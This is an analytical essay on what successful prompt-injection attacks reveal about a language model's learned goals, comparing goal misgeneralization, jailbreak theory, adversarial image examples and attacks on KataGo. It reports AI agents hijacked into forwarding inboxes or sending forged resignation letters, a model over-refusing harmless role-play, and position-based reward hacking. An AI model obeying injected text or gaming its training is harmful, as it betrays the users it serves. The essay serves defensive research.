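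Some attacks failed because of the language model used to write the injections. A model with safety training may refuse the task. With GPT-5 mini, 37% of searches at first produced no injection, and occasionally the model wrote one that warned the target not to trust the injection. Hofer's team reduced these problems by presenting the task as a security assessment. The attacking model's ability also mattered. For injections meant to work across tasks, replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 raised success on Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2% of attempts, with no change to the target or its training.

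An attack can also fail because the target model isn't capable enough to carry out the injected command. Hofer and colleagues suspect that this sometimes happened with Gemma3-4B, which gave in less often than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at its ordinary tasks. In such cases, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the model can tell a principal's instruction from a stranger's.

### What a failed attack shows

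A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail either because the defense works or because the attacker was too weak, had too small a budget or never got started. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that experiments can't prove a defense robust and can at best show that a serious effort to break it failed.

*RAISED* (2026), an October paper on another trained defense, describes testing the method on fixed attacks and then trying PISmith, a reinforcement-learning attacker, with its developers' released code and settings. For most combinations of model and defense, the attacker's reward stayed at exactly zero throughout. Although this could look like a perfect defense against an adaptive attack, the researchers wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claimed robustness only against fixed attacks.

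The repetition formula shows how easily this can happen. He and colleagues allowed PISmith 80 queries per scenario in their own tests. If each early attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 45% chance of failing all 80 times. An attacker that learns only from successes would not adapt at all during such a run.

Researchers working on image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) re-evaluated seven of their defenses by looking for faults in the attacks that had failed. For prompt injection, one check is to run the same attack with the same budget on the undefended model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defense isn't evidence that the defense works.

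## What a successful attack could show about a model's goal

Suppose an adaptive attack gets the mail assistant to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The training failed to prevent this, but the attack's success doesn't reveal what the assistant learned. The assistant may have mistaken the stranger's text for the user's, or it may have learned to obey anyone who writes in the right way. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already drawn a related distinction, using agents that play simple video games.

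### Right skills, wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play the game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The agent could still play well, but it had learned something closer to "go right" than to "get the coin". Training had never penalized this, because going right had always led to the coin.

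In goal misgeneralization, a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In capability misgeneralization, the competence itself breaks down, which Langosco and colleagues illustrated in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's input images. The difference matters because making a system more capable usually helps with incompetence but can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of its environment. Improving that model should reduce failures from incompetence, but if the agent scores outcomes wrongly, it will also plan more effectively toward the wrong ones.

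To make "goal" precise, Langosco's team compared two explanations of an agent's behavior. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of situations and actions in one run. One explanation treats $\tau$ as an attempt to earn some reward $R$. The other treats it as the output of a device $d$, a fixed set of responses with no aim. Each explanation gets a total probability, summed over the possible rewards or devices and weighted by their prior plausibility $\eta$:

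$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a test on a small grid, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-directed behavior for an agent that reliably walked to where its goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

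Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a looser definition that covers any learning system. It applies when a model received correct feedback in training and then, in a new situation, meets these conditions:

- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

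A model counts as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would quickly get it to do the task well. This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or desire anything.

One of Shah's examples closely resembles prompt injection. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order, and in training it often had a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It still navigated well. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure.

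Language models can show the same pattern. Shah's team gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknowns whose values the model had to ask the user for. Given the problem 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked for the value of 6. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct choice in the biased training data was always A, and the model trained on it chose answers by their position instead of their content.

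### An account from jailbreaks

Prompt-injection researchers also draw on *Jailbroken*, in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails against jailbreaks for two reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two kinds of training. One attack of this type succeeded on 22% of a set of harmful requests to GPT-4, but only 6% when the researchers replaced its key phrase with a neutral greeting.

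Mismatched generalization arises because a model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers. GPT-4 could read a common text encoding, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply used it. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the encoded requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, since safety training must also cover each new ability. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses this taxonomy, and presents attacks that combine several techniques as evidence for mismatched generalization.

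Training a model against one attack format may leave it vulnerable to most others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and even refused a harmless request written as role-play, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against that format. Yet for every harmful request in the main test set, at least one of the other attacks worked.

Mismatched generalization is close to goal misgeneralization, because the model stays competent while the intended restriction fails to carry over. With competing objectives, the model did learn the intended rule, but not firmly enough. For example, a mail assistant might have learned to ignore strangers' commands but also have a strong general tendency to carry out instructions, so that a well-written injection causes that tendency to override the rule.

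### Four rules that earn the same reward

The email example shows how a model could learn the wrong rule without making a single mistake in training. In a simple training set for the mail assistant, the user always asks for a summary, the supplier's email always ends with a command to forward the inbox, and the target is always a plain summary. At least four rules produce that summary:

- **Source rule:** follow instructions only from principals.
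- **Resemblance rule:** ignore text that looks like an attack.
- **Position rule:** ignore instructions that come late in the prompt.
- **Danger rule:** follow any instruction unless it asks for a dangerous action.

All four rules therefore have the same training loss, and the same reward in reinforcement learning. Which one the model learns then depends on chance and on what the network and the training method make easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect that models will tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal. For the mail assistant, recognizing a familiar phrase is probably easier than keeping track of who wrote each sentence in a long document.

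Real training sets are better than this one. StruQ's harmless injected commands count against the danger rule, and Meta SecAlign's varied placement counts against the simplest position rule. But Meta SecAlign's injected commands came after the user's instruction, so a model could succeed by following whichever instruction came first.

To find out which rule a model has learned, researchers need cases in which the possible rules would lead to different behavior. Langosco's team built such a case for CoinRun. The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to run to the wall instead of to the right. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, which supports the view that it had learned to go right.

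The table does the same for the mail assistant, with the prediction of each rule in four new cases.

| New case | Source rule | Resemblance rule | Position rule | Danger rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email ends with a polite request to write the summary in French | Ignores it | Follows it | Ignores it | Follows it |
| The user opens the conversation with wording common in attacks, telling the assistant to disregard her own saved preferences | Follows it | Ignores it | Follows it | Follows it |
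| After the email, the user asks a harmless second question | Answers it | Answers it | Ignores it | Answers it |
| A very long email opens with a passage that reads as though the user had typed it, asking for a new calendar entry | Ignores it, if the model can tell who wrote it | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it |

Each rule gives a different pattern of answers over the four cases, but no single case separates all of them. Ignoring the request for French, for example, fits both the source rule and the position rule. A real model may also give some weight to several rules, so researchers would need many versions of each case that differ in only one feature.

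A successful adaptive attack shows that some combination of features got past the defense, but not which feature mattered, because the search may change the wording, position and format at once and keeps whatever succeeds. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out a different problem with fixed benchmarks, which put adversarial instructions only in the untrusted role, as the training data does. A model that has learned to spot malicious text wherever it appears can therefore score as well as one that has learned to tell roles apart.

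Learning the wrong rule can also hurt users when nobody is attacking. The resemblance rule would make the assistant ignore a user who happens to write like an attacker, and the danger rule would make it refuse a user who wants to forward her inbox. As Ye and colleagues argue, a model that resists data theft by looking for dangerous uploads has to treat every upload request with suspicion, including the user's own. This leaves the model to decide what is allowed, which should be the user's decision.

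A few training examples on which the rules disagree may be enough to change what a model learns. In CoinRun, the agent learned to pursue the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. But developers have to know which examples to add, and training for a high average reward gives rare situations little weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can persist under training that approximately maximizes average reward, but not under training that minimizes the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable reward. In the paper's experiments, practical versions of this worst-case training were more robust, though they did not always find a policy that minimizes the worst shortfall.

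### From a successful attack to a conclusion about goals

The table makes it tempting to read a successful adaptive attack as proof that the model learned a surface rule. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The defended model scored almost perfectly on a fixed benchmark.
2. Adaptive attacks succeed against it.
3. A model that had learned to serve only its principals would not act on those attacks.
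4. Therefore, the model learned something narrower.

The first premise is true of several defenses. It suggests that the model has learned something that stops familiar attacks, but it does little to narrow down what, since all four rules are compatible with a near-perfect score on those attacks. If the premise were false, a successful attack might only mean that the training had no effect.

The second premise is also well supported, for example by the search attacks on Meta SecAlign and GPT-5 Mini. But those tests counted a scenario as broken if any one of hundreds of attempts worked, and the first success typically took dozens. If an office worker handled dozens of fraudulent letters correctly and then fell for one, she would have made a serious mistake, but her employer wouldn't conclude that she had been working for fraudsters all along. The argument depends on learning a rule being all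 or nothing, when a model can learn a rule to varying degrees.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is doubtful. A model that had learned the source rule might still act on an injection because it misjudged where the text came from. It might also have a competing tendency to follow instructions, as Wei and colleagues describe. Or, if every trained system fails on some inputs, the attack might have disrupted the model's processing in a way that has little to do with authority.

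### Two assistants and a forged letter

Two human assistants show what is wrong with the third premise. Ruth and Sam open the mail for the same employer, who has told them both to take instructions only from her. Each gets a letter on what looks like her letterhead, with a good copy of her signature and instructions to send the customer files to an outside address. Ruth checks the signature, believes that her employer wrote the letter, and sends the files. Sam sends them too, but he never wonders who wrote the letter, because he obeys any letter that sounds like an order.

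Ruth had learned exactly what her employer wanted, and the forgery worked on her anyway, so the third premise is false as it stands. A more plausible version is that a model serving only its principals would not act on those attacks *if it correctly identified their source*. But anyone making the argument would then also have to show that the model identified the source correctly, and they can't infer that from an attack success rate.

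The same gap appears whenever someone infers a goal from an action. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. Researchers can usually assume an animal's desire, such as for food, and work out its belief from its action, but they are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires of a language model.

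A formal result makes a similar point about agents that are not perfectly rational. The title of the original paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), states it. Suppose an agent has a reward function $R$, which says what it values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behavior with whatever errors it makes. Together they produce the policy $\pi$, the agent's behavior in every situation. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses the problem as

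$$H(R, p) > H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Even complete knowledge of the agent's behavior leaves some uncertainty about how it divides into values and errors. An assistant that forwards the inbox might serve the user and judge sources badly, or it might judge sources perfectly and obey every order. Separating these takes some further assumption or evidence about how the assistant makes its decisions.

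The employer can get that evidence about Ruth and Sam by correcting their belief about the source and seeing whether their behavior changes. Before they act, she tells them that a stranger wrote the letter. Ruth keeps the files, but Sam sends them anyway. The employer should also try the reverse, using a mild request on plain paper that really is from her. Once Ruth learns who wrote it, she does what it asks, while Sam leaves it in the tray because it doesn't sound like an order. The employer needs this second test because a nervous assistant might hold back the files whenever anyone mentioned a stranger, without caring who was entitled to give instructions.

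This is harder with a language model. A developer could keep the injected text unchanged and add a note that it comes from an outside website. If the model then ignored the command, it might have changed its view of the source, or it might only have learned to be careful after warnings. Similarly, Smith and colleagues point out that when a prompt changes a model's behavior, it is hard to tell whether it has changed what the model believes or led the model to play a role.

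The application has also already given the model a correction of sorts by labeling the email as tool output. If the model still obeys the email, it may have failed to identify the source, or it may have identified the source and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues point out that the model's output alone can't show which happened. A more direct test would change the model's internal record of where the text came from without changing the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried edits of this kind in *Readable Before Actionable*.

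The test also assumes that something can correct the belief. If Ruth judged every letter by its letterhead, and no stamp, phone call or reminder from her employer ever changed her mind, her belief that a letter came from her employer would be little more than a reaction to letterhead. It would then be hard to say how she differs from Sam. For a language model, the distinction between a wrong belief and a wrong goal is useful only if evidence other than the look of the text can change how the model represents the text's source.

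### Whether a hijacked agent fits the definition

A hijacked agent that competently carries out an attacker's task seems to show goal misgeneralization, though it counts as a case only if it meets every part of Shah's definition.

The definition requires correct feedback in training. StruQ and SecAlign meet this requirement, because every attacked example in their training sets favors ignoring the injected command. It is less clear whether commercial agents do. Their developers also want them to follow standing instructions in a programmer's project files, so some of their training may have rewarded obeying text returned by a tool. Shah and colleagues left a similar case undecided. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting, and seemed to have learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put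 helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded answers like that one.

Competence is easier to establish, provided the test requires it. An AgentDojo assistant that finds the right calendar entries and sends them to the attacker's address is using the same skills it would use for the user. In the Gray Swan competition, most successful attacks also left no sign of the harmful action in the agent's final reply. The tests of StruQ and the original SecAlign provide much less evidence about goals, because an attack succeeded if the reply began with a particular word, and a model can produce one word without pursuing any goal.

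The definition also requires that the model be capable of the intended task. In Ruth's case, that task is to serve the principals, which includes telling their text apart from a stranger's. If the model cannot do this when the imitation is good, one of the skills it needs has failed, and the failure is at least partly capability misgeneralization, even if the agent forwards the inbox skillfully. If the model can tell the texts apart and obeys the stranger anyway, goal misgeneralization is the better description.

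Shah's provisional test for capability, whether a little tuning would fix the behavior, doesn't settle whether the model could already identify sources. If a few extra training examples make it resist a certain kind of imitation, they may have led it to use an ability it already had, or they may have taught it one more surface rule, as apparently happened with Claude v1.3 and role-play.

Finally, the agent's behavior has to be consistent with some other goal. That goal would have to be more general than any one attacker's aim, because attackers want different things and the same model may do all of them. It could be to carry out whichever instruction sounds most authoritative, much as the agent in Shah's experiment followed whichever partner it had. The goal must also account for the attacks that fail. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted nearly every attempt in the Gray Swan competition, so "obey strangers"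 would describe its behavior very poorly. "Obey text that has certain features" might be a good description if researchers could name the features and predict which new attacks would work.

Some successful attacks are better evidence of such a rule than others. A template that works in many scenarios and on several models, as one did in that competition, suggests that the models share some response. A string of apparently meaningless tokens that works on a single prompt suggests no goal, and the device explanation in Langosco's definition may fit it better. CoinRun was a cleaner case because placing the coin at random was enough to make the agent fail, so nobody had to search for levels that did. An adaptive attacker selects inputs on which the model fails, so the results can't show how the model generally behaves in new situations. Langosco and colleagues say that goal and capability failures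 are hard to separate outside reinforcement learning, and give adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) as an instance.

### The objection that language models have no goals

Some readers will object that a language model has no goals, only tendencies to produce certain text after certain other text. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether an attack reveals a wrong goal.

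Shah's definition partly avoids the objection, because under it a goal is only a description of behavior. For example, researchers trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which only the wolves had snow around them, and it learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues describe this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, though nobody supposes that the classifier wants to find snow. In this sense, "goal" means the rule that best predicts what the system will do, and the table for the mail assistant would work just as well without the word.

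Some philosophers would reject the contrast between dispositions and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which wanting something means being disposed to do what would achieve it if one's beliefs were correct. Ruth was disposed to act in ways that would have served her employer if the letter had been genuine, so by this definition she wanted to serve her employer even as she gave away the files. The definition also explains why the correction test works, since the correction changes the belief but not the desire.

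Not every disposition is enough to count as a goal, however. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that beliefs and desires require both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that language models have the representations, but consider it an open question whether the models' behavior is stable enough to be best explained by goals. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal, and found that most did not use them fully. Both papers rely on evidence from models that are now old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behavior alone is not enough to determine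 whether an agent is goal-directed. They also looked for internal representations of the goal in an agent navigating a grid, and found a rough map of the agent's position and the goal's.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects to the other half of the term, "misgeneralization." In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, he argues that a system can't misgeneralize a goal it never had. For example, evolution never gave humans the concept of reproductive fitness as a goal, so people who use contraception aren't misapplying it. Similarly, a defended model may have learned only habits that happened to give the right answers in training, and no version of "serve only principals" that an attack could distort. Several people replied that the term refers to the goal an observer would infer from behavior. That settles the definition, but his distinction still matters in practice, because a model with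 a slightly wrong idea of who its principals are might need only a few corrective examples, while one with no such idea would have to learn it from the start.

To explain more than a list of habits does, a goal should predict how an agent behaves when its first attempt fails. Suppose the mail assistant accepts an injected command to forward the inbox, and the send function returns an error. An assistant with only a habit of executing commands might report the error and go back to the summary. One pursuing the attacker's task would look for another way to get the messages out, perhaps through a shared folder. This would show that the agent can use its skills for whoever manages to set the task. It wouldn't show any lasting loyalty to attackers, because a capable agent may pursue any task it has accepted with the same persistence.

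## The explanation from ordinary robustness limits

Trained systems often break under attack even when nobody disputes what they learned to do. Image classifiers learn to name the object in a picture and Go programs learn to win at Go, yet researchers who searched for weaknesses made even the best of them fail badly. If search can defeat systems with such plain objectives, it should also defeat a mail assistant that has learned to serve only its principals. The assistant's failures would then come from an ordinary robustness limit, which means that trained systems tend to fail on some inputs that are rare in normal use but can be found by search. Nasr and colleagues, who broke the twelve published defenses, regard prompt injection as an instance of the same problem that researchers had already studied for a decade in other systems.

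### Image classifiers

An adversarial example for an image classifier is a picture with changes too small for people to notice that make the classifier label it wrongly. In a standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker usually finds an effective change by following the gradient of the classifier's error.

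Many early defenses only hid that gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven worked this way. Some passed the image through a step that had no usable derivative. The harmful changes still existed, but the attacker's search couldn't find them. They replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, used similar methods for other kinds of obfuscation, and beat six of the seven completely and the other partly.

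By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defenses were testing them against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all thirteen defenses they studied, and found that most added no robustness. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without changing it to fit the new one.

One method that did hold up was to search for attacks during training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed. They chose the classifier's weights $\theta$ to solve

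$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization finds the most damaging change to each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand it. The resulting classifier labeled 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the strongest attack the team tried. Athalye and colleagues later attacked it themselves and measured 47%.

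Progress since then has been slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 such models, correctly classifies 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best classifier without this training correctly classifies 99.5% of ordinary images. Robustness to one kind of change also transfers poorly to other kinds. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds no defense that is scalable, provably secure and robust in practice.

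Language models probably make the problem harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that an attacker can give a language model any text, whereas attackers on image models could only change the original image slightly. If a decade of work has not solved the small, well-defined problem for images, it is not surprising that defenses fail on the open-ended one for text.

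Some of the remaining failures may not be mistakes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would plateau at about 90% as models and datasets grow. From a small test, they estimated that human accuracy would also plateau near 90%, because the attack sometimes changes an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Similarly, a few injections may exploit requests so vague that a careful human assistant couldn't tell what the user had authorized.

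### Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. The rules of Go determine who wins, so there is no doubt that KataGo was trained to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights.

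The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When they added a handwritten rule against such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures it. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

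KataGo does not appear to have wanted to lose. In these games, its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured, often until the move before. The adversary's win rate also dropped to 72% when KataGo searched longer, examining ten million positions per move, as one would expect if it was trying to win and had misjudged the position. Similarly, Ruth meant to serve her employer and misjudged a forged letter. A mail assistant's failures are harder to classify because it has no built-in estimate of who wrote each sentence.

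KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the patched networks, but after more training it won 47% of games against the same network when that network used enough search to play at a superhuman level. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses, each against an adversary trained to beat it. In these games the defended program examined 65,536 positions per move.

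| Defense | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Ring positions added to KataGo's training (network from May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive adversaries | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer, trained from the start | 78% |

In the nine-round defense, each new version of the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against, but was usually vulnerable to the next one. Prompt-injection defenses show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, but here the system's objective is not in dispute. The training did make attacks harder. One fresh adversary won 81% of games against the final version when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

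Bad luck on rare inputs only partly explains the failures in Go, however. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs, even after training on many games in which this shape was decisive, fail to represent it, though amateurs easily learn to recognize it. A comment on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes two possibilities: KataGo might almost have the right concept, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or there might always be another exploit to find. The later experiments fit the second possibility better, though most of the exploits belong to one family.

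### Features that predict well but break easily

One influential explanation of adversarial examples is that they come from what the classifier learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input $x$. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

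$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is also robust if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to $x$. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor a robust feature, such as the shape of an ear, over a faint pattern of pixels that predicts the label equally well. An attacker can reverse the faint pattern without visibly changing the picture.

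To show that such patterns carry real information, the team changed each CIFAR-10 image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabeled it with that class. A picture that looks like a dog might now be labeled "cat", and to a person the whole training set would look mislabeled. When the team chose the new classes at random, a new classifier trained only on this set still labeled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so the visible features pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the classifier had learned something from the faint patterns alone that held for unaltered images.

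Ilyas and colleagues don't rule out other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) says no explanation is widely accepted and argues for a different one. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can disturb one by slightly changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause. The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made them drop exactly the 70 features Elimadi had designed to be easy to disturb, which left less overlap. But these were toy networks, and Elimadi had made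 those features fragile simply by making them much weaker than the rest.

The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues apply to the mail assistant if $y$ is $+1$ for text with a principal's authority and $-1$ for text without it. In a training set full of obvious injections, sounding like an attack is a useful feature, because it reliably marks text without authority. It isn't robust, because an attacker can reword the email. An assistant that relies on this feature has learned a surface rule, and relying on that rule makes it vulnerable to search. The assistant's having learned surface patterns can therefore explain why it has ordinary robustness limits, and both descriptions can be true of the same failure.

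An ordinary robustness limit can also exist without a surface rule. If overlapping features cause the limit, an assistant might track the source of each sentence quite well and still have a representation of the source that an attacker can disturb with irrelevant text.

The comparison with images is also imperfect, because the assistant has an advantage that an image classifier lacks. An image attacker can alter every pixel, so the classifier has no completely safe feature to rely on. The supplier can alter every word of the email but not the tool label that the application puts on it. An assistant that used only such labels to decide which instructions to follow would be immune to any rewording. If the label was available in training and the assistant still relied on wording, "all trained systems have limits" is an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't explain why the model didn't learn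 to use the label.

Resistance to attack would not prove that a model had learned the intended rule. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time on its own disputed images. The average had to be 50%, because every choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. These agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81% of the time. Training had made these classifiers harder to fool without fully teaching them the categories that people use.

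### How little a successful attack shows

A short calculation shows why a successful attack does so little to separate the explanations. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the assistant learned some rule narrower than the source rule, and $S$ the hypothesis that it learned the source rule but applies it imperfectly. Suppose that a strong adaptive attack would succeed 98% of the time if $N$ were true and 90% of the time if $S$ were true, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. All of these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $N$ after a successful attack is

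$$P(N \mid \text{break}) = \frac{0.98 \times 0.5}{0.98 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.52.$$

The attack raises the probability only from 50% to about 52%, so someone who was undecided about the assistant's goal should remain almost as undecided as before, even though the attack may be a serious security problem.

More successes don't help much either. Ten successful attacks would raise the probability of $N$ from 50% to about 70% if they were independent, but ten variations on one trick are closer to one piece of evidence. A failed attack would be more informative. With the same numbers, it would lower the probability from 50% to about 17%, provided the attack was strong enough to succeed so often under both hypotheses.

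The figure for $S$ is as high as 90% because of how image classifiers and Go programs have fared against attackers with large budgets. It should be much lower for an attack that takes little effort. Suppose a plain, unoptimized injection would work on the first try 30% of the time under $N$ and 3% of the time under $S$. One success would then raise the probability of $N$ to about 91%. How hard the attacker had to search can therefore matter more than whether the attack eventually worked.

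### The comparison with deceived people

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company defends Atlas, a browser with an agent that can act for the user. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". In its example, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox, and the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent reads the planted email and sends the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

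In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to limit the damage an attack can do. A confused deputy, an older term from computer security, is a program that misuses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the classic case, a compiler had permission to write to a company's billing file, and a user got it to overwrite that file by naming it as the destination for some output. The compiler had no goals of its own, so the comparison explains the failure without referring to goals.

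Both comparisons make the innocent explanation plausible, but the comparison with deceived people fails in several ways. For example, it assumes that the model has a false belief about who wrote the text, and whether it does is part of what researchers want to find out.

People also notice repeated attempts. An employee who receives fifty strange letters will become suspicious and warn her colleagues. But an attacker can practice on a model that remembers none of the earlier attempts, then use a successful attack against every copy. The Go adversaries also trained against opponents that didn't change during training, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update the program while someone is learning to exploit it.

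Many successful injections resemble scams, such as those that present the attacker's task as a required step before the user's. Some other attacks would not deceive a person. Pandya and colleagues broke SecAlign with strings of tokens chosen by an algorithm, and the cyclic attack in Go fails against human amateurs. A meaningless string of tokens doesn't offer the kind of story a fraud victim usually acts on, which would have been a good reason to act if it were true.

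Finally, the assistant has a weaker excuse for obeying than Ruth, because it receives the forged text with an accurate tool label, while she had only the letter itself to go by.

### Whether any model could separate instructions from data

Some researchers go further and argue that no language model could reliably separate instructions from data. If they are right, an attack would eventually succeed whatever the model had learned, so we could not infer anything about the model's goal from a successful attack.

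The National Cyber Security Centre argues that the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for language models, because they have no built-in boundary between data and instructions. A model might still be able to learn this boundary, since a network can compute functions that depend on the role labels. Developers could also change the network to mark every token with its source.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves that, within its mathematical framework, if a model has any chance of showing some behavior, there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that only makes forwarding the inbox improbable would therefore leave a way to trigger it. But the framework treats a model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components, which may not describe a real model closely. The theorem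 also doesn't show that an attacker can find such a prompt, fit it into an email and get it past a tool label.

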